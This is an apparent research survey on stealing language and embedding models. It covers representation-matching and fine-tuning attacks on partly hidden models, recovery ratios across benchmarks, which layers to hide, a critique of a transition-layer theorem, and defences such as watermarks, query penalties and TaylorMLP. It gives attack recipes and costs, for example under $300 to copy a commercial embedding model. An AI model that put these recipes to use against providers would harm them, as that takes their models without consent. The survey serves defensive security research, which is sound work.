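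If the labels came from the victim, the experiments measure how much an attacker learns from the victim's outputs and open weights together. If the labels came from the datasets, FT-closed is closer to repairing a damaged model with public training data, and everything the replica learns about the victim comes from the open weights. Such an attacker needs no queries, so limiting queries or adding noise to the outputs would not help the owner. The source of the labels matters even more for the larger attack sets, which have up to 500,000 examples. The largest includes 180,000 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 150,000 from Baize, a collection of conversations in which ChatGPT wrote both sides. A replica trained on those answers would be learning partly from other companies' models.

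The doubt about the labels matters less for the conclusions about which layers to hide. If public data alone can repair a model with a missing last layer, hiding that layer protects even less than Huang and colleagues claim. Their evidence that hiding early layers works doesn't rest entirely on the uncertain labels, since SEM used the victim's own vectors and also failed there. The doubt matters most for fidelity, because dataset answers contain no trace of the victim's particular mistakes, which an attacker doing reconnaissance wants to copy. Checking how often the replica repeats the victim's wrong answers would help settle the question, but the distillation ratio doesn't measure this.

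### Representation matching and the theft of embedding models

SEM is based on the attack that Tamber and colleagues used against commercial embedding models. Customers pay for the vectors these models produce because search software uses them to find documents whose vectors are close to the query's. A chat provider can return only text, but an embedding provider has to return the output of its last layer, which is what representation matching requires. In the notation above, the whole model is the hidden part, with nothing above it, and the API returns H(x).

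This signal contains a lot of information. *Can't Steal?* (2022), a study of models that turn images into vectors, found them easier to steal than classifiers, because a vector contains more information than a label or a list of class probabilities. Attacks that recover the input instead of the model support this. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed prompts almost perfectly from the hidden vectors of several open-weight language models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), an attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions exactly.

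Tamber and colleagues built their replicas from two sizes of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters. They averaged BERT's last-layer vectors over the tokens of a text and added a learned linear map to give the result the same length as the victim's vector. Training then maximised the cosine similarity between the two vectors, t from the victim and s from the replica. Both have length 1, so

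‖t − s‖² = 2 − 2 cos(t, s)

and minimising the squared error would amount to the same thing. The training texts were up to 8.7 million queries and passages from MS MARCO, a dataset built from web searches. Collecting the vectors cost about $88 from OpenAI or $68 from Cohere, and training the larger replica took 268 hours on one rented graphics processor, at a cost of about $198. The whole attack therefore cost less than $300 per victim.

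The table gives the larger replica's results on the 0-to-100 measure of search quality. The familiar tests use MS MARCO passages, and the unfamiliar ones use 17 other collections on subjects such as medicine and finance.

| Victim and tests | Victim alone | Replica alone | Replica's queries, victim's passages | Victim's queries, replica's passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, familiar | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
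| Cohere, unfamiliar | 52.8 | 47.1 | 51.9 | 47.3 |
| OpenAI, familiar | 71.7 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| OpenAI, unfamiliar | 52.5 | 46.7 | 47.4 | 49.7 |

The replicas trained only on MS MARCO but kept about 89% of each victim's score on unfamiliar material. The last two columns are a better measure of fidelity, because a search that mixes vectors from two models works only if both models place texts in nearly the same positions. Replacing the original Cohere model's query vectors with the replica's lowered the score by less than one point, but the replica's vectors for unfamiliar passages were clearly worse.

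The attack may not need many API calls. Cohere had published its vectors for the MS MARCO passages and for the collections behind the unfamiliar tests, which any attacker could use as free training data. Tamber and colleagues advise providers not to reveal such details needlessly and to start from a base model that outsiders cannot easily guess.

Tamber and colleagues claim only to be the first to steal embedding models for search, and the general method is older. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) describes earlier attacks on image models that used mean squared error, among other losses. There are also important differences between Tamber and colleagues' attack and the version that Huang and colleagues ran:

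- Tamber and colleagues started from a trained BERT, and Huang and colleagues from random weights.
- Tamber and colleagues matched one vector per text, and Huang and colleagues matched vectors from inside the model that other layers still had to process.
- Huang and colleagues cite Tamber and colleagues for their learning rate of 0.00015 and 500 warm-up steps, but Tamber and colleagues report 0.00004 and 50. Different versions of the paper may explain this.

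The success of embedding theft is therefore poor evidence that SEM can rebuild a missing layer from scratch, and embedding providers can infer little about their own risk from SEM's failure on early layers.

Later research has concentrated on defending these services. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same sequence of querying, collecting vectors and training, and proposes watermarks that help an owner recognise a stolen copy but don't prevent the theft. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) aims to stop the theft earlier. An ordinary customer's texts tend to produce vectors in a small region of the available space, whereas a thief wants to cover as much of it as possible, so the defence penalises users according to how much they cover. *StolenEncoder* (2022) gives reasons to be cautious about defences that look for suspicious users. Abnormal queries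 are hard to define because embedding models are supposed to serve many different tasks, and a provider may not be able to link all of an attacker's queries. An honest customer who indexes a broad collection of web pages could also look like a thief. Three defences that altered the returned vectors were insufficient in the *StolenEncoder* tests.

Matching another model's vectors has also become a normal way to build embedding models. *Jasper and Stella* (2024) trained a student on the joined vectors of several teachers. Tamber and colleagues had tried the same with their two victims, Cohere's and OpenAI's models. On six tests, the combined replica averaged 57.7, compared with 56.7 for the replica of Cohere's model alone and 55.0 for the replica of OpenAI's. In *MoganBert-TR* (2026), training a Turkish model to match an open model's vectors raised its search score from 0.24 to 0.59, on a scale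 from 0 to 1, before any training on search itself.

*Giga-Embeddings* (2026) trains a student model to reproduce the teacher's similarity scores between a query and a set of candidate texts. The student doesn't need the teacher's vectors as targets, so the two models' vectors can differ in length. A provider that returned only similarity scores would still supply the training signal this loss requires.

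## How much reasoning, reading and knowledge the copy recovers

A replica can match its victim on one kind of test and fall far behind on another. In *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) measure this by dividing the replica's score by the victim's. The result is the distillation ratio, which they call the recovery ratio. They define the replica's score as an average over random choices of attack data and starting weights, so a single attack gives only an estimate of the ratio.

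The tests follow Meta's report on Llama 2 and consist of sixteen benchmarks in six groups:

| Group | Benchmark | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | PIQA | Choose the better of two ways to do an everyday physical task |
| | Winogrande | Choose which of two words fits a gap in a sentence |
| | HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible of four continuations |
| | ARC-easy, ARC-challenge | Choose the answer to a school science question, usually from four |
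| Reading comprehension | BoolQ | Answer yes or no to a question about a passage |
| | OpenBookQA | Choose the answer to an elementary science question from four |
| | LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage |
| | SQuADv2 | Write a short answer found in a passage |
| World knowledge | NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA | Write a short factual answer |
| Code | HumanEval, MBPP | Write a short program that passes a set of tests |
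| Mathematics | GSM8K | Solve a school-level word problem |
| General ability | MMLU | Choose the answer to an exam question from four |
| | BBH | Write the answer to a difficult reasoning problem |

The model only has to rank the right option above the others in the multiple-choice tasks, but it has to write the answer in the other tasks.

### Recovery with only the last layer hidden

For Llama2-70B with only its last layer hidden, Huang and colleagues report the following average ratios:

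| Group | FT-closed | Representation matching (SEM) |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Reading comprehension | 69.3% | 71.2% |
| World knowledge | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| Code and mathematics | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The two attacks train the missing layer on quite different signals, yet their results differ by no more than about four points in every group. At first glance, reasoning seems easy to copy and knowledge hard.

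The results of the third attack, FT-all, cast doubt on that interpretation, because the replica's ratio varied widely between benchmarks in the same group. It was 100% on BoolQ but 55.3% on SQuADv2, although both consist of questions about a passage given to the model. In the knowledge group, it was 72.3% on TriviaQA and 40.1% on NaturalQuestions.

The reading average also appears to count SQuADv2 twice, once by exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and once by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. In a related experiment, Huang and colleagues hid the last two layers of Llama2-70B and attacked with FT-all. The reading average there is 66% with both SQuADv2 scores and 81% with F1 alone.

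### What a guess is worth

PIQA has two options per question, so a model that guesses scores about 50%. Llama2-70B scores 80.7%, so a replica that has learned nothing still has a ratio of 62%. When Huang and colleagues hid the first two layers of Llama2-70B instead of the last two, the FT-all replica scored 50.5% on PIQA. It recovered almost none of the original's ability, even though its ratio was 62.6%.

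A simple correction is to subtract the guessing score from both models. If r is the replica's score, v the victim's and c the score for guessing, the chance-corrected ratio is

(r − c) / (v − c)

The chance-corrected recovery ratio is 0 for a replica that scores at chance and 1 for a replica that matches the victim's score. For PIQA with the first two layers hidden, it is (50.5 − 50) / (80.7 − 50), or about 2%. The next table applies the correction to all eight multiple-choice benchmarks, using the scores that Huang and colleagues report for Llama2-70B and its FT-all replicas.

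| Benchmark | Guessing | Victim | Last two layers hidden: score | Ratio | Corrected | First two layers hidden: score | Ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 98% | 95% | 50.5 | 63% | 2% |
| Winogrande | 50 | 74.7 | 72.9 | 98% | 93% | 51.2 | 69% | 5% |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 82.2 | 79.5 | 97% | 95% | 25.8 | 31% | 1% |
| ARC-easy | 25 | 80.4 | 76.3 | 95% | 93% | 25.6 | 32% | 1% |
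| ARC-challenge | 25 | 53.2 | 50.2 | 94% | 89% | 20.5 | 38% | −16% |
| BoolQ | 50 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 98% | 95% | 37.9 | 44% | −33% |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 44.8 | 44.0 | 98% | 96% | 24.4 | 54% | −3% |
| MMLU | 25 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 101% | 101% | 23.2 | 37% | −5% |

With the last two layers hidden, the correction lowers the commonsense average only from 96% to 93%, so the replica does recover nearly all of this ability. With the first two hidden, the correction lowers the average from 47% to −1%.

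Correct guesses also raise the overall averages. A program that guessed on these eight benchmarks and failed all the others would have an average ratio of 23% against Llama2-70B. Huang and colleagues found about the same ratio for replicas of the fully secured model and of the one with its first two layers hidden, so neither replica had recovered anything that these tests could detect. In practice, ratios for Llama2-70B therefore range from about 23% to 100%. The floor for Llama2-7B is about 26% because its own scores are lower.

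Choosing the guessing score takes some judgment. Replicas of two different victims scored exactly 37.83% on BoolQ, which suggests that each replica gave one answer to every question. A replica that always gave the opposite answer would score 62.17%, which is 72% of Llama2-70B's score before correction. With 62.17% as the guessing score, the corrected BoolQ ratio for the model with its last two layers hidden is 93% instead of 95%. The correction also magnifies noise when the victim scores close to chance. On OpenBookQA, Llama2-70B is only about 20 points above chance, so each one-point change in the replica's score moves the corrected ratio by about five points.

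Huang and colleagues also average in two ways. For Llama2-7B with its first layer hidden, the same scores give 25.0% when they divide the replica's score by the victim's on each benchmark and average the ratios, and 30.8% when they divide the replica's average score by the victim's. The second method gives more weight to benchmarks on which the victim scores highly. Both figures are correct, but comparing them would suggest a difference between attacks where there is none.

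### Choosing an answer and writing one

On the eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the replica of Llama2-70B with its last two layers hidden kept between 89% and 101% of the victim's lead over guessing. It did worse on every benchmark that required a written answer:

| Benchmark | Victim | Replica, last two layers hidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 61.4 | 49.5 | 81% |
| LAMBADA | 75.1 | 57.3 | 76% |
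| TriviaQA | 73.5 | 52.7 | 72% |
| MBPP | 24.8 | 16.0 | 65% |
| HumanEval | 25.0 | 13.4 | 54% |
| SQuADv2, F1 | 67.4 | 35.6 | 53% |
| GSM8K | 53.2 | 27.8 | 52% |
| NaturalQuestions | 32.4 | 15.2 | 47% |
| SQuADv2, exact match | 51.2 | 1.5 | 3% |

These scores need no correction, since a replica trained from random weights scored below 0.3% on all of them.

Answer format separates the strong results from the weak ones better than the six capability groups do. Reading comprehension results vary so much because that group includes benchmarks of both formats. The replica matched the victim on MMLU, which tests a great deal of factual knowledge, but scored more than a quarter lower than the victim on TriviaQA.

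One likely reason is that small errors do less harm when the model only has to rank options. If the new layer slightly distorts the logits, the right option will usually still rank first, whereas a written answer can fail at any token. If the new layer caused a fatal error at 1% of positions, independently of each other, a 5-token answer would avoid one 95% of the time, but a 100-token worked solution would do so only 37% of the time. Real errors are neither independent nor always fatal, and length can't be the only reason, since NaturalQuestions requires only short answers and has one of the lowest ratios.

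The two SQuADv2 scores suggest a second reason. The replica kept about half of the victim's F1 score but almost none of its exact-match score, so it often wrote some of the right words without giving the exact expected answer. It may have replied in full sentences or kept writing after the answer. It could have learned these habits from FT-all, because half of FT-all's training examples came from Alpaca, whose answers are often whole sentences.

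However, the SEM results are evidence against answer style as the main cause. Training on the victim's own vectors should preserve its way of answering, yet with the last layer hidden, SEM scored only two points higher than FT-closed on reading. Small errors in the new layer would better explain why the two scores are similar.

Some of the ratios also rest on very few questions. HumanEval has 164 problems, and Llama2-70B solved 41 of them while the replica solved 22. Four more solutions from the replica would have raised the ratio by ten points.

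### Facts in the open layers

The replica answered 52.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly after training on 51,000 general instructions and exam questions. This training data can have supplied few of the answers, since the replica of the fully secured model trained on the same data and scored 0.00%. Nearly all the facts must therefore have come from the open layers, which the attacker already had.

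"Recovered" is thus misleading here, because the attack restored the model's ability to turn stored facts into answers and transferred few if any new facts. When only the first two of Llama2-70B's 80 layers were hidden, the attacker already had most of whatever stores its facts, yet the replica scored 0.00% on TriviaQA. A low knowledge score therefore doesn't show that the attacker lacks the facts.

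The replica loses part of the victim's knowledge even when only the last layer is missing. Very little of this loss can come from training overwriting facts in the open layers, because FT-closed, which freezes those layers, recovered 58.3% on the two knowledge benchmarks, compared with 56.2% for FT-all. Either the last layer stores some facts itself, or the new layer is too inaccurate to bring out facts that the earlier layers still hold. Turning the TriviaQA questions into multiple choice would help to decide between these explanations, since a replica that could pick the right answers but not write them would still have the facts.

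### Gaps in the attack data

The effect of the MMLU training questions in the attack data is clearest when the attack otherwise fails. Huang and colleagues hid single layers of Llama2-7B in turn and attacked each version with FT-all. With the 17th of its 32 layers hidden, the replica scored 43.2% on MMLU, compared with the victim's 45.8%, a corrected ratio of 87%. No other benchmark had a corrected ratio above 25%, and TriviaQA's was below 1%, so the replica had learned little beyond the kind of task that the attack data covered.

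The weakness in mathematics and programming varies between victims. The basic attack data include no dedicated collection of such problems, which might contribute, but this probably isn't the main cause because it should affect all victims similarly. The next table compares five victims with one or two layers hidden at or near the top, again under FT-all. The MMLU row is corrected for guessing.

| | Llama2-70B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 | Phi-1.5 |
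|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 79 and 80 of 80 | 31 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 31 and 32 of 32 | 23 and 24 of 24 |
| MMLU | 101% | 123% | 68% | 99% | 107% |
| TriviaQA | 72% | 74% | 36% | 69% | 78% |
| NaturalQuestions | 47% | 53% | 31% | 87% | 82% |
| SQuADv2, F1 | 53% | 59% | 48% | 63% | 82% |
| HumanEval | 54% | 101% | 33% | 90% | 88% |
| GSM8K | 52% | 78% | 1% | 86% | 77% |

On the mathematics benchmark, GSM8K, the ratio ranges from 1% for Mistral-7B to 86% for Phi-2, although the attacker used the same data against both. The copies recovered mathematics better than TriviaQA knowledge for Llama2-7B and Phi-2, but worse for Llama2-70B and Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B's scores were unusually low throughout. The reason is unclear, but the fixed training recipe may have suited it badly.

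The percentages for Llama2-70B are therefore not a reliable general ranking of how easily each ability can be copied. With all five models, the attack recovered performance more fully on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the attack data covered well, than on TriviaQA or SQuADv2.

All five victim models also date from 2023, although Huang and colleagues presented the final version of their study at a conference in November 2025. Llama2-7B solves only about 18 of the 164 HumanEval problems, so the 101% in the table means that its replica solved about 18 as well. Current models solve far harder problems and often write long reasoning before they answer. Long reasoning gives small errors more opportunities to affect the answer, but it also gives the model a chance to correct them. None of these benchmarks measures which effect is larger.

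### More attack data

With the last layer of Llama2-7B hidden, increasing the attack set from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the average ratio of the copy's score to the victim's from 86.5% to 96.9%, closing about three quarters of the gap. An owner who tested only against the smaller attack would overestimate how much protection hiding the layer gives.

The larger sets differ from the basic one in content as well as size:

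| Source, thousands of examples | 51,000 set | 100,000 set | 200,000 set | 300,000 set | 500,000 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 25.5 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| MMLU training questions | 25.5 | 50 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Baize (medical, general and programming conversations) | 0 | 0 | 120 | 150 | 150 |
| MathInstruct (mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| OpenOrca (answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 |

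The mixture of training data stays the same only in the step from 51,000 to 100,000 examples. Larger sets also include programming conversations, mathematics and answers from stronger models, so the improvement can't be attributed to quantity alone. The improvement may also overstate how much of the victim the attacker copied. Training on mathematics problems could raise a replica's GSM8K score above its victim's, and that ratio above 100% would offset a loss on another benchmark when the ratios are averaged.

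Extra data made almost no difference when Huang and colleagues hid the first layer instead. The average ratio was 25.3% with 51,000 examples and 25.8% with 500,000, while guessing would give about 26%. The replica's MMLU score rose from 24.3% to 26.4%, still close to the 25% expected from guessing. Even with the larger dataset, it answered fewer than one in a thousand TriviaQA questions correctly.

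### Copying knowledge through text alone

An attacker who sees only text has none of the victim's layers, so every fact in the replica must come from either the public model the attacker started with or the victim's answers. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that this severely limits imitation. They fine-tuned public models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the replicas picked up its style but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training answers did not cover well.

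*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) reports a more recent measurement. The victim was GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, and the replica started as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attacker could see only text and had 500 queries. It chose its questions step by step, looking for new topics in the victim's previous answers and favouring those the replica was most uncertain about. Dai and Dong measured how often the two models agreed on test questions in three professional fields, averaged over five runs. The last column corrects for guessing, assuming four options per question for the medical tests and five for the legal one.

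| Benchmark | Field | Answer | Agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | Multiple choice | 62.3% | 50% |
| MedMCQA | Medicine | Multiple choice | 50.2% | 34% |
| CaseHOLD | Law | Multiple choice | 41.5% | 27% |
| ConvFinQA | Finance | Calculation, in a conversation | 37.8% | 38% |
| FinQA | Finance | Calculation | 28.4% | 28% |

These figures measure fidelity, so they can't be compared directly with the distillation ratios for partly open models. The agreement is modest, and the replica disagreed with the victim on more than half of the questions in three of the five tests. The advantage of multiple choice is also less clear here, because after the correction the replica agreed with GPT-4.1 more often on the conversational finance questions than on the legal ones.

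It is harder to judge how much of the agreement came from extraction. Llama 3.1 had already learned a good deal of medicine from its training data, and two competent models often give the same correct answer without either having copied the other. Dai and Dong's formal definition of the attacker's advantage accounts for this by subtracting the replica's performance before the first query from its performance after the last. Agreement at the end of the attack does not measure that advantage, because it includes answers the starting model already knew, just as an uncorrected ratio includes lucky guesses.

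The improvement from a larger query budget is better evidence that the replica learns something from the attack. In the medical tests, increasing the budget from 500 to 1,000 queries raised the replica's agreement with GPT-4.1 from 62.3% to 68.5%. The extra answers may have taught the replica medical facts, or how GPT-4.1 tends to choose when it is uncertain. Measuring agreement on the questions that GPT-4.1 gets wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

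## Why hiding early layers protects more than hiding the last one

The owner of a partly open model must choose which layers to hide, and Huang and colleagues compared four options. DarkneTZ hides only the last layer. Their own method, SOLID (called SCARA in an earlier version of their work), hides the first one or two. SAP-DP hides everything after the sixth layer and adds random noise to the logits, and the fully secured model hides every layer. The table gives the average distillation ratio after an FT-all attack, with the share of parameters hidden in brackets.

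| | Llama2-70B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ (last layer) | 77.9% (1.25%) | 86.5% (3.2%) | 73.7% (3.2%) | 88.9% (3.2%) |
| SOLID (first one or two layers) | 21.9% (2.5%) | 25.3% (3.2%) | 22.5% (3.2%) | 23.9% (6.3%) |
| SAP-DP (all but the first six) | 21.8% (92.5%) | 24.4% (81.3%) | 22.4% (81.3%) | 22.3% (81.3%) |
| Fully secured | 22.8% (100%) | 25.9% (100%) | 22.8% (100%) | 22.4% (100%) |

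Guessing alone achieves ratios in the low to mid twenties, so by this measure hiding one or two early layers protected the models as well as hiding every layer.

The gap in Llama2-70B remains when the number of hidden layers is equal. SOLID hides two layers in that model and DarkneTZ hides one, but when Huang and colleagues hid two layers in each case, the ratio was 74.9% for the last two and 21.7% for the first two. The comparisons for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B also hide the same number of layers, one for each method. The SAP-DP results provide little evidence about whether its noise helps, because SAP-DP also hides more than four fifths of each model.

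### Where the protection drops

To find out how far up the protection extends, Huang and colleagues moved the hidden part through three 32-layer models and repeated the attack. They hid one layer at a time in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and two adjacent layers in Phi-2. The percentages below are the replica's average score divided by the victim's, so they are slightly higher than those in the first table.

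| First hidden layer | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 26.4% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 30.7% | 27.9% | 55.9% |
| 9 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 71.0% |
| 15 | 31.9% | 28.2% | 76.1% |
| 17 | 36.9% | 28.8% | 72.5% |
| 21 | 51.0% | 29.8% | 71.4% |
| 25 | 68.9% | 42.1% | 77.2% |
| 31 | 86.2% | 64.1% | 87.9% |
| All layers hidden | 31.4% | 26.1% | 25.6% |

Huang and colleagues call the point where the drop occurs the transition layer. They place it at the 14th layer in Llama2-7B, at the 24th in Mistral-7B and right after the first pair of layers in Phi-2. The boundary is sharp only in Phi-2. In Llama2-7B, the attacker's results improve steadily over the upper half of the model.

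Which layers an owner must hide also varies too much between models to guess. Hiding the ninth layer fully protects Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, but hiding the ninth and tenth layers of Phi-2 leaves the attacker with 71% of its performance. Of the positions tested, only the very first layers protected all three models when hidden.

### What the customer loses

Customers who fine-tune the open layers get nearly the same results whether the owner hides the first layers or the last. Llama2-70B solves 53.2% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K before fine-tuning and 64.1% after fine-tuning with nothing hidden. It reaches 62.4% with the first two layers hidden and 62.5% with the last two hidden. On programming, it does slightly better with the first two layers hidden (44.0%) than with the last two hidden (42.4%).

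Hiding early layers also reduces the work the protected hardware has to do during training. Backpropagation can stop at the lowest open layer, so the hardware only has to run the hidden layers forwards. If the last layer is hidden, gradients have to pass back through it to reach the open layers.

The number of hidden layers matters much more. Fine-tuning raised Llama2-7B's GSM8K score from 20.2% to 29.3% with nothing hidden and to 29.0% with the first layer hidden. With the first five layers hidden, the score reached only 21.8%, so the customer lost about five sixths of the benefit. Huang and colleagues did not report results for two, three or four hidden layers, so it is unclear whether an owner could hide an extra layer without customers losing much of the benefit. SAP-DP is worse still for customers. After fine-tuning on legal questions, Llama2-7B scored 90.8% under SOLID but 51.8% under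 SAP-DP, the same as without fine-tuning.

### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, a theorem based on their simplified transformer layer, X + A(X)·X, where A(X) holds the attention weights. In a model of L layers, one layer is hidden at position αL, where α = 0 is the bottom and α = 1 is the top. The attacker has the exact weights of every other layer but rebuilds the hidden one with weights that differ from the originals. The theorem describes the output, rescaled to a fixed size, as L goes to infinity.

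The proof follows one column of X, which contains one number for each token. It splits the column into a shared part, the same for all tokens, and the differences between tokens. It then makes two claims about each layer:

- The sum of the column, which measures the shared part, exactly doubles.
- The differences grow by a factor of at most 1 + b, where b is less than 1. The number b bounds how much of the differences between tokens survives attention. (The paper writes it as β.)

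The proof counts the doubling only in the (1 − α)L layers above the hidden one, but counts the growth of the differences in all L layers. Relative to the shared part, the differences are then at most a constant times

((1 + b) / 2^(1−α))^L

This shrinks to zero as L grows whenever

α < log₂(2 / (1 + b))

For b = 0.5, the threshold is log₂(1.333), or about 0.415, which would correspond to roughly the first 33 layers of an 80-layer model. If the hidden layer is below the threshold, then by the theorem every token almost surely ends up with the same vector. The replica is then useless because it cannot distinguish the words of a prompt.

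The theorem proves much less about layers above the threshold. It shows only that, for some victim and some input, the replica's output does not collapse in this way. A replica can avoid collapse and still be a bad copy, so the theorem does not prove that hiding late layers fails.

### Does the argument hold?

The doubling claim is false for ordinary softmax attention. Softmax makes each row of A(X), which lists the weights one token gives to all the tokens, sum to 1. The proof also requires each column to sum to 1, which is usually not the case.

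A two-token example shows this. Each token's vector is a single number, 1 for the first token and 0 for the second, and the product of the layer's two learned weights is ln 3. The first token's attention scores are then ln 3 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 3/4 and 1/4. The second token's scores are both 0, so its weights are 1/2 and 1/2. The layer's outputs are 1 + 3/4 = 1.75 and 0 + 1/2 = 0.5, which add up to 2.25, but the proof requires 2. The proof fails because it treats the eigenvectors of A(X) as perpendicular to one another, which is generally true only of symmetric matrices.

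Even if the doubling claim were true, there would be no threshold. The claim is supposed to hold for any weights, so the sum would double in both the layers below the hidden one and the rebuilt layer. The differences would then shrink relative to the shared part as ((1 + b)/2)^L, which goes to zero wherever the hidden layer is, and even if no layer is hidden.

The intact victim does collapse in this simplified model, for a reason that doesn't depend on the faulty claim. Halving each layer's output doesn't matter, because the theorem rescales the output anyway. After halving, each token's new vector is the midpoint between its old vector and a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. The theorem limits the size of the learned weights, so no attention weight can get arbitrarily close to zero, and every layer pulls the tokens closer together by at least a fixed proportion. With infinitely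 many layers, all the tokens end up with the same vector, except on special inputs where the average cancels to zero. The replica and the victim therefore share the flaw that the theorem describes.

Real models evidently don't collapse like this. They have a finite number of layers, and each layer also has a feed-forward network and value matrices, which transform the vectors before attention averages them. The theorem leaves out both, and either can move the tokens' vectors apart again.

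One of Huang and colleagues' own experiments also counts against the theorem as an explanation. In the simplified model, a layer's only learned weights are the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights, so hiding those two matrices in the first layer should be enough to defeat the attacker. When the researchers did this in four real models, FT-all still achieved ratios between 65% and 86%. In Llama2-7B, the ratio was 85.6% with the query and key matrices hidden and 56.3% with all the first layer's attention matrices hidden. It fell to 29.5%, the level of guessing, only when they hid the whole layer. This isn't a strict refutation, because the theorem assumes the open layers are fixed and FT-all can adjust them. But much of the protection seems to come from the feed-forward network, which the theorem doesn't cover.

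The observed positions do not support the formula either. It would give the right positions if b were about 0.48 for Llama2-7B, 0.19 for Mistral-7B and 0.92 for Phi-2. Without an independent measurement of b, one can choose values that make the formula fit almost any result.

### The evidence without the theorem

The experimental evidence is much stronger than the theory. Hidden early layers resisted FT-all, FT-closed and representation matching in all five main models, and for Llama2-7B, giving FT-all ten times as much training data made almost no difference. The difference in protection between hiding early layers and hiding the last one is also far too large to be noise.

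The experiments don't show why the attacks fail or whether a better attack would succeed. One simple explanation is that an error in the first layer passes through every other layer, while an error in the last layer passes through none. The attacker's starting point fits this explanation. With random weights in Llama2-7B's first layer, the loss is 11.1, which is worse than the roughly 10.4 (ln 32,000) that a model would get by giving all 32,000 tokens the same probability. With random weights in the 31st layer, the loss is 3.1, so the attacker starts with a model that already works fairly well and only has to repair it.

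The attacks on early layers may therefore have needed much more training, or a better starting point than random weights. FT-closed and FT-all trained only briefly and with small steps. Representation matching trained for far longer and still failed, which is the best evidence that too little training was not the only problem. Still, the results suggest only that early layers are hard to rebuild from random weights with these methods, and do not establish the minimum resources an attack would need.

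### How SOLID chooses its layers

An owner could find the smallest safe set of hidden layers by attacking every candidate, but this would require a full training run each time. SOLID replaces the attack with a quick estimate called distillation difficulty. For a set of hidden layers I, this is

DD(I) = the model's average loss when the layers in I have random weights

Huang and colleagues measure this score on about 1,500 examples, half of them exam questions and half general instructions, and average it over three sets of random weights. SOLID computes the score with only layer 1 hidden, then with layers 1 and 2, and so on, until the score is at least 95% of the score for the fully hidden model. This procedure gave two hidden layers for Llama2-70B, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, and one for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

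An attack has to lower the loss to work, so the loss before it cannot in general be close to the loss after it. The justification assumes that the two are close because training moves the weights of a large network very little. With the 21st layer of Llama2-7B hidden, however, the loss starts at 8.9, close to the 10.4 that comes from guessing tokens uniformly at random. After the attack, the replica achieves 51% of the victim's average score, so training must have lowered the loss a great deal.

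The score does better as an empirical predictor. Across different sets of hidden layers in four models, its correlation with the average distillation ratio was between −0.92 and −0.98, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. It is less informative near the boundary, where an owner most needs it, because a slightly higher loss means little once a model is producing nonsense. In Llama2-7B, hiding the 17th layer gives a score of 10.4 and hiding the seventh gives 10.3, yet hiding the seventh protects the model better.

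The 95% rule is also hard to reconcile with some of the reported scores. Llama2-7B meets the rule, since the fully hidden model scores 11.19, which sets the threshold at 10.63, and hiding the first layer gives 11.11. Phi-2 has a threshold of 10.75, but hiding the first two layers gives only 10.07. For Phi-2, SOLID should have continued to a larger set of layers, unless the researchers used different data when choosing them.

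The method failed on OPT-350M, Meta's 24-layer model with 350 million parameters. The correlation was weak, no stronger than −0.33, and hiding middle layers gave the best protection. SOLID considers only sets that begin with the first layer, so it could not have selected the middle layers alone even with a perfect score. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's small size, but one model is too little evidence to separate the effect of size from that of other design differences.

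*SecureInfer* (2025) argues more broadly that depth is a poor guide to which parts of a language model need protection, because models spread meaning across many layers, attention heads and token positions. The results for OPT-350M and Phi-2 partly support this, since the best position to protect depends on the model, but the larger models still show a strong effect of depth.

### Other ways to release part of a model

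TaylorMLP lets customers run a model on their own machines without giving them all its original weights. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, apply it to the feed-forward network in each layer, whose i-th output is

yᵢ = ⟨Wᵢ, Act(z + b)⟩ + cᵢ

Here z is computed from the layer's input, Act is a fixed nonlinear function, and Wᵢ, b and cᵢ are weights (this b has nothing to do with the theorem's). The owner picks a typical value z₀ and replaces Act with its Taylor series around that point, a sum of powers of z − z₀. Instead of the weights, the customer receives z₀ and the coefficients of the series. For each power n ≥ 1, these are

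Θᵢ,ₙ = Wᵢ ⊙ Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative. Using more terms makes the result more accurate but slower to compute. With terms up to the fourth power, Llama-3-8B matched its original average accuracy of 44.0% and took 4.3 times as long per token. The delay is deliberate, since it discourages large-scale use by people who have not obtained the original weights from the owner.

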